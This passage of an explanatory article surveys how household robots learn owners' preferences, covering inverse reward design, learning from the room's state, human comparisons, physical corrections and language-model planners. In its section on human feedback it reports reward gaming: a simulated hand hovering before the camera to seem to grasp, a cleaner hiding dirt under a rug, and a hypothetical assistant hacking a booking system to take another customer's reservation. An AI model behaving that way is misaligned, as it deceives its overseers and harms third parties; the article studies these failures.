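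In simulation, the demonstrator ignored one or two of four features in ten initial demonstrations, then gave at most five targeted ones. Asking about the features that varied most recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones, and came close to matching a version given the right answer. But when the neglected feature was staying close to the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that satisfied the demonstrator's preferences on the other three features happened to stay low.

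Twelve people then taught a real arm. Sometimes the robot just asked for more demonstrations, sometimes it first carried out the path it rated best, and sometimes it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers compared the rewards learned before and after on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best.

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in score |
| --- | --- |
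| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Carried out its current best path | −0.016 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that helped, and the gain was small. Much of it came from the special weighting the program used to interpret the new demonstrations. Without that weighting, the demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the results no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. People moved the arm differently after hearing the feature named, and relaxed their control over the other features. However, they didn't find the work any easier, and five preferred hearing the feature while five preferred seeing the robot's path.

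The researchers told every participant that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore tests whether naming a feature helps people teach it, but not whether the robot can tell a distracted person from an indifferent one, which is the harder part for a vacuum. An owner who doesn't mind how close the vacuum passes to the sofa would produce widely varying distances, as a distracted owner would. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

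### The room as evidence

Few owners will guide a robot by hand through even ten demonstrations. But Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a home already contains evidence of what its owners want, because they have spent years arranging it to suit themselves. Lindner and Shah (2021), in *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, give the example of a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Even if the visitor has never seen one before, they know not to knock it down, because somebody must have put a lot of work into it.

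The 2019 paper turns this into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It treats the room as the last frame of a demonstration that nobody recorded. If *s*₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and Alice is the person who lives there, the likelihood of that state is

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(past, *s*₀ | θ),

where the sum covers every past that could have ended in *s*₀. The probability of each past comes from multiplying three things: the chance of its starting state, the chance that Alice took each action, according to the noisy-rational model, and the chance that each action had the result it did. RLSP then looks for the weights θ that best explain *s*₀, given a prior over the weights.

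Suppose, for example, that a vase stands beside a hallway and Alice has walked past it ten times. On each pass, she breaks it with probability 0.2 if she is indifferent to it and 0.01 if she is careful. The robot finds the vase intact.

- An indifferent Alice leaves it intact with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107.
- A careful Alice leaves it intact with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904.

Starting from even odds, the robot should believe that she is careful with probability 0.904/(0.904 + 0.107), or about 89%. It depends heavily on how often she has walked past:

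| Times Alice passed the vase | Chance that she is careful |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 74% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 20 | 99% |

An intact vase that Alice never passes is no evidence of what she thinks of it, because it would be intact either way. Things that happen without any effort aren't evidence either. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, point out that a vase gets dusty under almost any reward, so a dusty vase doesn't suggest that Alice likes dust. The robot has to know that dust settles by itself, though. If it thought vases stayed clean unless someone made them dirty, it would conclude that Alice had made an effort to get a dusty one.

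This kind of evidence is most useful to a robot vacuum for inferring unstated constraints. If a lamp has survived for years beside a busy doorway, people probably steer around it. If a half-finished jigsaw puzzle is on the carpet, someone has spent time on it and probably wants it left alone. But the room contains much less evidence about when to vacuum or how loudly, since an afternoon nap leaves no visible trace.

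### Combining the room with the instruction

The inferred reward is not much use alone. RLSP assumes that Alice was trying to bring about the state the robot finds, so that state tends to score very well, and the robot's best plan is often to do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add the reward that she stated:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec.

Here θ_Alice contains the weights inferred from the room, θ_spec contains the weights in the stated reward, and λ sets how much the stated reward counts. Suppose breaking the vase loses the robot 4 points under the inferred reward, but driving through it gains 2 points under the stated reward because the robot finishes sooner. The robot breaks the vase if 2λ is more than 4, so λ has to stay below 2 to prevent this.

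The researchers tested RLSP in small grid worlds, each with a stated reward that left something out, apart from one easy case:

- In the room, the robot has to reach a door and a vase stands on the shortest route.
- In the toy train world, a train also runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it.
- In the apple world, a basket near some trees already holds two apples. The stated reward is zero, but Alice wants more apples picked.
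- In the battery world, the train stops unless the robot gives it a new battery. The stated reward mentions the train in the easy version, but only the door in the hard one.
- In the last room, the vase is far from Alice's route but on the robot's.

They compared RLSP with following the stated reward alone and with two side-effect penalties. One penalised any difference from the features of the starting state. The other was the relative reachability penalty from the previous section.

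| World | Stated reward only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
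| Distant vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The robot that avoided all differences broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Both penalties also discouraged changing the battery, which uses up something the robot can't replace. RLSP did better because it can distinguish changes Alice would welcome from those she wouldn't. One battery was missing and the train was running, so she probably wanted it to run. RLSP also inferred that she disliked batteries, which explained the missing one almost equally well. That mistake did no harm here, but it could in a house where the owner keeps spares.

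The zero row of the earlier table is the case of the distant vase. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot drove through the vase. A robot that planned for both possibilities, that Alice cares about the vase and that she doesn't, could take a few extra steps to avoid a 50% chance of destroying something she cares about. RLSP instead plans with a single best estimate of the weights.

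The failure also disappeared when the robot did not know where Alice had started. She might have started at the other door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. Suppose, in the earlier example, that she is equally likely to have passed the vase ten times or never. The chance that it is intact is then about 0.95 if she is careful and 0.55 if she is indifferent, so the robot should be 63% confident that she is careful.

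RLSP also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been acting. When the estimate was too short, the robot learned little, because one or two actions could serve almost any goal. When it was too long, the robot still learned what to avoid but was worse at inferring what to do, because someone who has collected only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples very much.

These worlds are proofs of concept, designed to show what RLSP can and can't do. The researchers chose the features by hand and gave the robot complete knowledge of how each world works. They also tuned λ for every method, including the ones they compared RLSP with.

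### Does a messy room mean that the owner wants a mess?

A robot can't assume that the owner of a messy room wants it messy, even if a tidy room shows that its owner wants it tidy. A robot vacuum that made this assumption would leave crumbs all over the carpet.

Shah and Krasheninnikov accept that if Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't encourage cleaning, even though the reward she stated might. Ideally, they write, the robot would notice the conflict and ask her what to do. They added the two rewards together as a simple way to demonstrate the algorithm. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that if Bob's room is messy because he has been too busy to clean it, a robot can't easily infer from the room how clean he would like it to be. They conclude that this evidence can reduce the need for human guidance but not eliminate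 it.

How wrong the robot's inference is depends on what it knows about Bob's week. Suppose that if he cares about cleanliness, his room is messy on 10% of days when he has time and 80% of days when he is busy. If he doesn't care, it is messy on 90% of days either way. The robot starts out thinking he is equally likely to care or not, and then finds a mess.

- If it assumes that he has time, it should think that he cares with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%.
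- If it knows that he is busy, the probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.9), or 47%.

In the second case, the robot correctly infers almost nothing from the mess. The first robot has the same evidence but a worse model of the person.

The authors' reply is good enough when an owner has asked for the living room to be vacuumed. The robot knows from the command that the owner wants some cleaning, so it can use the state of the room mainly to infer constraints, such as leaving the jigsaw alone. The reply is weaker on how clean the room should be, because the dust an owner has put up with could reflect either how clean they like the room or how busy they have been.

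A similar problem arises when Alice is partway through changing the room, because RLSP treats the state it finds as the end of her plan. If she has pushed the sofa into the middle of the room to paint a wall, the robot may infer that she likes it there. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that RLSP also assumes one person produced the whole scene. In a family home, the toys on the carpet may suit the child who left them but not the parent who asked for the vacuuming.

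### Beyond grid worlds

RLSP adds up every possible past, which is feasible only in a very small world. The 2021 paper introduced a version called Deep RLSP that samples likely pasts instead. It trains one neural network to guess which action led to the present state, and another to guess what the state was before that action. By alternating between them, the program can run time backwards. A third network learns the features, so that nobody has to write them by hand. Each update of the reward then has three steps:

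1. Run backwards from the observed state to see what the person probably did.
2. Run forwards from where that past began, using behaviour that suits the current estimate of the reward.
3. Raise the weights on features that are more common in the backward runs, and lower those on features that are more common in the forward runs.

If the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase will break in the forward runs but never in the backward runs, because those start with it intact. The update therefore moves the estimate towards Alice wanting it whole.

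Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies such as the Cheetah, a two-legged runner. They trained a policy on the true reward, then had Deep RLSP learn from a single state taken from one of the policy's runs. They compared it with a much simpler rule, which rewards the robot for staying similar to the observed state and ignores the past. The table shows average scores under the true reward over three runs.

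| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | Similarity to the observed state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

Deep RLSP learned something useful in all three tasks, but the simple rule beat it at running. The recorded state includes speeds as well as positions, so a single frame of a running Cheetah shows most of what running involves. Simulating the past helped more with less obvious skills. Deep RLSP learned to balance fairly well from one frame of the Cheetah balancing on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over. The simple rule produced nothing that resembled balancing.

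These results don't show that the method would work in a real living room. The program still needed a simulator to predict what each action would do. In the balancing test, it looked back at most ten steps, because small errors in the backward networks build up, and the researchers found those networks hard to train. But the state of Alice's living room is the result of years of activity. Neither the 2019 paper nor the 2021 one used a physical robot, and Lindner and Shah wrote that the approach was unlikely to work as it stood for real-world robotics.

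Research on tidying robots uses a narrower form of the same evidence. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015) uses where a person has put other objects, along with patterns across many people, to predict which shelf they would choose for a given object. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark in which a robot must place new objects in a partly arranged room without disturbing the existing order. These methods are easier to apply because they look for patterns in the arrangement without reconstructing how it came about, but they cover only where things go.

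Where the next object belongs can depend on why people arranged the others as they did. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) describes people's choices in kitchens and living rooms with four considerations: whether a place is practical, whether it is convenient given the person's habits, whether it keeps similar things together, and whether most people would find it appropriate. A mug beside the sofa may suit its owner's habits even if most people would consider it out of place. A robot that can't tell which consideration the owner was following might carry the mug back to the kitchen every evening.

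A robot that watches someone rearrange a room sees the room before and after, so it doesn't have to guess at its earlier state. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose teaching robots this way. When a person pushes a robot's arm onto a new path, many features change at once, and the robot can't be sure which of them prompted the correction. In their method, the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays the same, so the object must be the reason for the correction. People can also use the method to express preferences about how objects relate to each other, which they can't convey by moving the robot. An owner who lifts a laptop cable out of the vacuum's path but leaves the rug where it is gives the robot evidence about how to treat cables.

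## What can a robot learn from people's ratings, choices and corrections?

An owner who is unwilling to give a robot repeated demonstrations can still judge whether it vacuumed well. A robot can learn from these judgements through a reward model, which is trained to predict how much a person would approve of a behaviour. The robot then trains on those predictions instead of a hand-written reward function.

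### From choices to a reward model

Suppose an owner watches clips of two runs, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and R_A and R_B are the totals. The program that fits the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R_B − R_A)).

This is the noisy-rational model from the previous section with only two options, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If the totals are equal, the owner picks A half the time. A one-point lead for A raises that to 73%, and a three-point lead to 95%. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

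The program fits the model by adjusting it to make the owner's actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the clip the owner picked. If the owner picks A, the loss is 0.31 when the model puts A one point ahead and 1.31 when it puts B one point ahead. Adding the same amount to both totals doesn't change the loss, so the program can learn from a choice that one run was better than another, but not that either was good.

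In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) scaled learning from comparisons, which researchers had studied for years, up to large neural networks. A simulated robot kept practising while a person compared clips of its movements, each one or two seconds long, and each batch of answers improved the reward model the robot was training on. The average comparison took three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robot tasks.

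A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so the robot learned to satisfy their own taste.

An owner could instead rate each run out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For the simulated robots, comparisons also trained the reward model much better, even when the scores came from the true reward and so contained no human error. They think this is because the size of the rewards varied so much.

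People also sometimes tap the wrong clip. Suppose the model scores clip A ten points above clip B, and the owner picks B by mistake. The loss is 10, and the program may distort the whole model to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the loss for that mistake to 3.

The timing of the comparisons also matters. When they all came from the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, a program trained this way sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, and repeated the same volley endlessly. Similarly, if an owner judged only a new vacuum's clumsy first runs, the vacuum might learn not to hit the furniture but learn very little about how clean the floor should be.

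### What a single choice leaves open

Suppose the owner picks run A over run B, and A was both quieter and kept clear of the toys on the carpet. The choice doesn't show which difference mattered, because every explanation in this table predicts it equally well. The robot starts by giving each explanation a probability of one third.

| What the owner cares about | Chance of picking A (quiet, clear of toys) over B (loud, through toys) | Chance of picking C (quiet, through toys) over D (loud, clear of toys) | Belief after the owner picks A, then C |
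| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet only, worth 2 points | 88% | 88% | 59% |
| Toys only, worth 2 points | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both, worth 1 point each | 88% | 50% | 33% |

After the first choice, all three beliefs are still one third, and they would stay at one third after a hundred more choices between A and B. The second comparison changes the beliefs at once because it separates quiet from toys.

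A robot can look for such comparisons itself. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) described a program that gives each possible set of reward weights a probability. A person's answer removes some probability from every set, and more from those that made the answer unlikely. The program designs the pair of runs whose answer should remove the most probability in total. In simulated driving, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't design the runs. The team then tried it with real people.

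However, an answer can remove volume without teaching the robot anything. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library for these methods, notes that later researchers found the volume calculation ill-posed. If the robot offers two identical runs, for example, every explanation gives each answer a 50% chance. Either answer then removes half of the volume, but it removes it evenly, so the robot's beliefs stay the same.

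The alternative is to choose the comparison with the highest expected information gain, measured in bits, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For the three explanations above, the two measures give:

| Comparison | Volume removed by the less useful answer | Expected information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical runs | 50% | 0 bits |
| A against B | 12% | 0 bits |
| C against D | 50% | 0.3 bits |

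Volume alone doesn't distinguish the useless first row from the useful third one. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports experiments in which choosing by volume produced several comparisons between options that people couldn't tell apart. Choosing by information avoided this and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. An "About Equal" button helped the volume method a great deal, but learning was still slower than with the information method.

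To choose which clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this did worse than choosing clips at random. A vacuum's app that sent its owner the five best comparisons together would also waste most of them, because the top few are nearly identical, according to *APReL*.

The owner could also say that the toys were the reason. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) adds questions about features to the comparisons, and tests the idea on driving preferences with seven features, such as speed and distance to other cars. Asking about features directly addresses the problem of A and B if toys are among the features the robot can measure.

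### Approving of what the camera shows

One of the simulated robots in the 2017 project, a hand, was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only looked as if it was grasping it. The people comparing the clips approved, and the reward model correctly learned what they approved of. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

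DeepMind's post on specification gaming lists the hand as a case where the human feedback itself was inaccurate. The post adds that more feedback can correct a robot that exploits errors in its reward model. That works when the reward model is wrong about something people can see. More clips from the same camera would not have corrected the hand, because hovering would still have looked good to the people rating it.

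The same thing could happen with a vacuum. Suppose one run collects all the dust in 15 minutes and another pushes it under the sofa in 10. Both clips end with a floor that looks clean, so the owner prefers the faster run. Osei's simulated cleaner hid dirt under a rug to satisfy a crude sensor, and here the owner's judgment of the clips replaces the sensor. The program learns to value a room that looks clean on video, even though the owner meant to approve of one that was cleaned quickly.

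A clip can also completely hide a drawback of the robot's behaviour. The simulated robot tasks originally penalised large turning forces at the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because a person watching the clip can't see those forces. Similarly, if a vacuum's app played its clips without sound, the robot couldn't learn from the owner's choices how much they minded noise.

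People can therefore rate behaviour as better when it is actually worse. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) cited an experiment on a task with a known reward in which this happened, because training made the results harder for people to evaluate. Anca Dragan, a roboticist who worked on both the driving study and the study of physical corrections described below, had by then joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. She described an AI assistant that can't get a table at a full restaurant, so it hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with its user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

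### Corrections by hand

People don't always wait until the end to judge a robot. If an arm carries a mug too high above the table, someone may simply push it down. Robots traditionally treat a push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its old path. In 2017, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that the push shows the robot's objective was wrong, and that the robot should update it while still doing the task. Their method has four steps:

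1. The robot plans a path ξ_R that is best under its current weights θ.
2. When the person pushes, the program bends the rest of the path smoothly in the direction of the push. The result, ξ_H, is its guess at the path the person wanted.
3. It compares the total features Φ of the two paths and updates the weights: θ_new = θ_old + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).
4. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

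The number α sets how much a push changes the robot's weights. Suppose the only feature is the mug's height, which totals 40 on the planned path and 25 on the path inferred from the push. If α is 0.01 and the weight on height starts at 0, the new weight is 0.01 × (25 − 40) = −0.15. The robot now gives height a small penalty, so it keeps the mug lower for the rest of the trip.

Ten people tried this on a real arm, with three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. They pushed the learning arm with significantly less force and for less time than an arm that returned to its old path, and the learning arm stayed closer to the desired motion. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of how well the robot understood them was 5.1 for the learning arm and 1.7 for the other, but they didn't find the learning arm any more predictable. One person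 said that after a hard enough push it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

The study made the pushes unusually easy to interpret. The researchers chose the goal and showed it to the participants, who all had technical backgrounds. The robot also considered only two features, its speed and the one that needed correcting. A real push changes many features at once, as Ngui and colleagues recognise in their work on moving objects. Bajcsy and colleagues also left open how far a correction should carry over to later tasks. For example, an owner who shoves a vacuum out of the hall as guests arrive may not mind it being there tomorrow.

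Newer robots learn from corrections on a much larger scale. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a model that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions. It trains on demonstrations, on its own attempts and on corrections from experts who take over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. The company reported that this training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry in real homes, assembling boxes and making espresso.

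That is mainly a gain in skill. An expert who takes over because a shirt is slipping would do the same in any home, so the correction doesn't show whether this family wants its shirts folded or hung up. To learn preferences that differ between households, the robot needs corrections from the people who live there.

### Turning remarks into conditions

Many of those corrections will be spoken. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024), five people aged 65 to 85 each discussed 74 to 85 household tasks that a robot might be about to do. They said how the robot should respond, why, and whether anything would change their answer. Agreement among them was low, averaging 0.23 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement.

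The researchers turned each answer into one of four responses: do the task now, do it later, remind the person to do it, or leave it alone. They then attached any conditions. One participant was glad to have a robot put away pots and pans, but "it shouldn't cause ruckus when I'm asleep". That became two entries:

| Condition | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The user is not asleep | Do it now |
| The user is asleep | Do it later |

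Recording the preferences as fixed rules would have taken 76.5 rules for every 100 scenarios, and a rule about pots wouldn't apply to vacuuming. The system, TAACo, therefore describes each task by more general concepts, such as whether an action is noisy or an object is fragile. GPT-4 scores how well each concept fits, from 1 to 10. A small neural network, trained only on one person's answers, then predicts that person's response from those scores and eight yes-or-no facts, including whether the user is asleep. If pots and vacuums both score high for noise, a remark about pots can change the predicted response to vacuuming.

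The researchers tested each system on tasks that the person had discussed but the system had not seen. With 40 answers from that person to learn from, the results were:

| System | Correct responses |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed rules, with "do it now" as the default | 46% |
| TAACo without the concepts | 58.5% |
| TAACo without training on people's reasons | 64.4% |
| TAACo | 70.9% |
| TAACo with concept scores corrected to match the person's reasons | 89% |

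According to the abstract, TAACo beat the fixed rules by 54%, a relative gain equal to 25 percentage points. If its reported 16% advantage over GPT-4 is also relative, GPT-4 scored about 61% when given the same history of answers. The rules did badly because they covered only 17% of the new tasks.

Removing the reasons from training lowers the result by 6.5 points, as the third row shows. The responses alone fit several explanations, as in the confusion between quiet and toys, and a reason helps to pick out the right one. The last two rows differ because GPT-4 sometimes scored a concept oddly, or in a way that this particular person would not have.

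Both problems appear in the paper's example of putting away pots while the user is asleep. The robot should do this later. The rules and GPT-4 would have had it put the pots away immediately. TAACo would have let the user sleep, but only by luck, because it would have had the robot never put them away on the grounds that a pot involves an open flame.

In general, though, TAACo erred on the side of doing nothing. Most of its mistakes were skipped tasks, and it would have carried out a task that the person wanted left to them in only 9% of cases. It had no chance to learn some preferences. For example, one participant didn't want the robot touching their pet, but neither of the two pet-grooming tasks was among the examples TAACo had learned from.

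Five people are too few to show how well this would work for others, and they answered questions about imagined scenes. Forty answers is also a lot to ask for, although an owner could give them as occasional remarks over several weeks. A robot would still need some way to tell that its owner is asleep, which the test provided as a fact.

### When people don't choose as the model assumes

All these methods depend on a model of how people's choices relate to what they want. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, acknowledges that the usual formula assumes a particular kind of random error, and that the robot may infer preferences badly when people are irrational or biased in other ways. Dragan goes further and says that people give wrong feedback about what they want, partly because they are irrational and partly because they don't see everything, so a robot that takes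 the feedback at face value learns the wrong reward.

The harm this does depends on the kind of error. Suppose the owner values a thorough run one point more than a quick one that leaves hair under the sofa. The program assumes the owner follows the formula exactly.

| How the owner chooses | Picks the thorough run | Advantage the program infers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the formula assumes | 73% | 1 |
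| Taps at random one time in five | 68% | 0.78 |
| Looks only at the open floor, where the quick run seems one point better | 27% | −1 |

Random taps weaken the preference, but the program still ranks the runs correctly. If it allows for them, as Christiano and colleagues' system does, it can recover the full one-point advantage. If the person looks only at the open floor, the ranking is reversed, and collecting more choices makes the program more confident in the wrong answer. After 100 choices, 73 of them for the quick run, the quick run is about 10²⁰ times as likely to be one point better as one point worse, if the two started out equally likely.

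Dragan mainly proposes that a robot should keep track of its uncertainty about the reward instead of settling on a single best estimate. This helps when a person's choices fit more than one reward. Suppose an owner compares runs with one, two and three passes over a rug, and always prefers more. These choices fit a reward that gives a point for every pass, but also one that gives points for the first three and takes points away for any more, because the rug starts to wear. A robot that uses only the first reward may make 20 passes, while one that considers both has a reason to stop at three, as the cautious planner in inverse reward design would.

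She accepts that this does not protect against systematic bias. The robot in the last row of the table isn't uncertain, because its evidence overwhelmingly favours the quick run. In 2024, she thought that mistakes in learned rewards were doing little damage, since AI systems couldn't yet do much that mattered or pursue a learned goal very well in new situations. The wrong-drawer experiment in 2026 suggests that a robot arm can learn a bad habit from its reward even if it doesn't pursue that reward very well.

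*B-Pref* suggests that future programs could estimate how a particular person's choices go wrong and correct for it. If the vacuum's program were told that the owner couldn't see under the sofa, it would treat the owner's choices as evidence only about the open floor. But it couldn't learn this from the choices themselves, because an owner who doesn't see the hair under the sofa will pick the same runs as one who sees it and doesn't mind.

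Telling the two explanations apart requires changing what the owner sees, as OpenAI did when it drew white lines for the hovering hand. The app could add a picture of the floor under the sofa to each clip. If the owner then switches to the thorough run, they had missed the hair. If they keep choosing the quick one, they probably don't mind it.

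## Can a language model's general knowledge fill the gaps?

Demonstrations, ratings and corrections all take effort from the owner, and a robot new to a home has none of them. A language model can supply initial guesses, or a prior, on the first day because its training text contains a great deal about what people usually want.

### From an instruction to an action

A language model gives a probability to any piece of text that might come next. SayCan, a method from 2022, uses those probabilities to choose among skills that a robot already has. As *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* sets it out, SayCan picks the skill with the highest value of

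P(description of the skill | instruction) × P(robot can complete the skill | its present state).

The first number comes from the language model and measures how well the skill fits the request. The second measures whether the robot can actually do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vacuum has three skills:

| Skill | Fit with "vacuum the living room" | Fit if the prompt adds "a baby is asleep on the sofa" | Chance of completing it |
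| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum at full power | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Vacuum on the quiet setting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wait for an hour | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 |

When the prompt contains only the instruction, full power scores highest, at 0.54. Mentioning the baby in the prompt changes the ranking without an engineer having to write a rule about babies or choose a weight for noise. Waiting then scores 0.6, the quiet setting 0.27 and full power 0.09.

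But the model could use what it had learned about babies only because the prompt mentioned one. A vision-language model that receives camera images along with the instruction can pick up such facts from the images, then either choose among skills or produce a whole plan.

### A vacuum that looks before it cleans

At Ghent University, Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with a TurtleBot 4, a research robot based on the chassis of a robot vacuum. The robot only simulates cleaning, by driving around the room. GPT-4o decides when it should switch between three modes:

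- In observation mode, the robot turns on the spot and takes ten pictures, one per second, covering half a circle. GPT-4o lists the people, pets, activities and other clues in them, then uses the list and the pictures to decide what to do.
- In cleaning mode, the robot drives in a straight line, slows down near objects and turns in a random direction after a collision. It keeps taking pictures, and goes back to observing if GPT-4o finds that cleaning may now conflict with someone's values.
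- In docking mode, the robot returns to its charger and stops.

In the prompt, GPT-4o is "a value-aware vacuum cleaner" whose objective is to "maintain cleanliness while respecting the homeowner's values". The prompt also describes the three modes, gives the current time, and includes an instruction to reason step by step about values, timing and the consequences of each action. The program then feeds this reasoning back to GPT-4o for a final decision and has it write a short explanation for the owner.

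The researchers tried the robot in a living room under three conditions.

| What was happening | Decision | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person on the sofa was watching a film | Wait | Cleaning would be noisy |
| The person was using a phone, with no film playing | Clean | Using a phone doesn't require silence |
| A dog was moving around near the robot | Don't clean | The dog could get hurt, and the noise could scare it |

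A hand-written reward function would need a feature for each of these situations. GPT-4o can respond to any activity it recognises in a picture, including ones no engineer thought to list.

These decisions seem sensible, but Abbo and colleagues didn't measure how often the system chose well. They only observed what it did, first with pictures they had picked by hand from a dataset of daily activities and then in the living room. A coin toss for each decision would have produced the same three choices one time in eight. They warn that language models can be inconsistent and biased, and that sending pictures of a home to an outside model raises privacy problems. They also decided against using models that reason at length and putting worked examples in the prompt, because both would have made the robot slower to react.

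The prompt also refers to the homeowner's values without naming any of them. It doesn't specify how to weigh a clean floor against a quiet evening, so GPT-4o in effect supplies the weight *w* on noise that the instruction left open. That weight may not suit the person on the sofa. Someone who keeps the television on for company might prefer a clean carpet, while someone using a phone might be talking to their doctor and need quiet. Abbo and colleagues suggest letting people describe their habits and preferences, by voice or in writing, and adding those descriptions to the prompt.

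### Working out what "it" refers to

A model can have a lot of knowledge about households and still fail to use it. People often refer to things as "it" or "the heated one" and expect the listener to work out what they mean from what they said earlier. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested how well robot planners handle such references.

The researchers began with six kinds of simulated errand, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and kept only the ones that SayCan could complete using LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small language model. They used GPT-4o-mini to make each instruction sound more natural and to generate an earlier conversation between the person and the robot. They then replaced object names with vaguer expressions, either in the instruction alone or in the conversation as well. The vaguest version kept only the first object name in the conversation.

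The table shows how the same planner did. The last column gives its success rate when a remedy described below came first.

| How the person referred to objects | Success | Missed the right object | Found it, but the plan failed | Success with the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By name | 46.9% | 22.6% | 30.5% | 59.0% |
| Vaguely in the instruction | 30.1% | 38.8% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| Vaguely in the conversation too | 22.1% | 53.9% | 24.0% | 29.3% |

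Across the main combinations of model and planner, vague instructions lowered the success rate by 7.4 to 36.9 percentage points. Most of the drop came from missing the right object. In one failure, a person asked the robot to chill "the outer layer of the sandwich." The planner correctly picked up the bread but then put it down, apparently because it could not determine whether the person meant the lettuce.

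Among the attempts in which the planner found the right object, the share that then failed rose from 39% to 52%. Failed plans are rarer in the bottom row only because the planner found the right object in fewer attempts.

Vague words don't account for all the failures, either. When the planner got the instruction without the conversation and with every object named, it succeeded 57.7% of the time, though it had completed all of these tasks when the researchers selected them. Rewording the instructions more naturally therefore seems to have made it fail about two-fifths of the tasks, although some of that could be chance variation between runs.

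The remedy is to have the language model rewrite the instruction clearly and concisely before it starts planning. Jiang and colleagues found that the models could often work out what a vague expression meant when explicitly asked to, but failed to do so while also producing a plan. Separating the two jobs raised this planner's success by 6.5 points on average. Warning the model about possible vagueness, asking it to reason step by step and showing it examples all helped less, and none raised success by as much as one point in the conditions shown in the table.

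The largest gain in the table, 12.1 points, came on tasks where the person had named every object, so there was nothing vague to resolve. The planner did about as well on those tasks when the researchers removed the conversation, so much of the gain probably came from clearing away irrelevant talk. With the vaguest references, the planner still failed seven times in ten.

Jiang and colleagues focused on small models because robots often have little onboard computing power. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but these results don't show by how much. Each vague expression in the test also has a correct answer that a careful listener could find in the conversation or the scene. But two careful listeners could reasonably fill many of the gaps in "vacuum the living room" differently.

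### Common sense and one person's habits

In 2023, Wu, Antonova and colleagues, in *TidyBot*, measured how far common sense goes when people differ. Their robot picks things up off the floor and puts them away, and the right place depends on the owner. It learns the owner's system in three steps:

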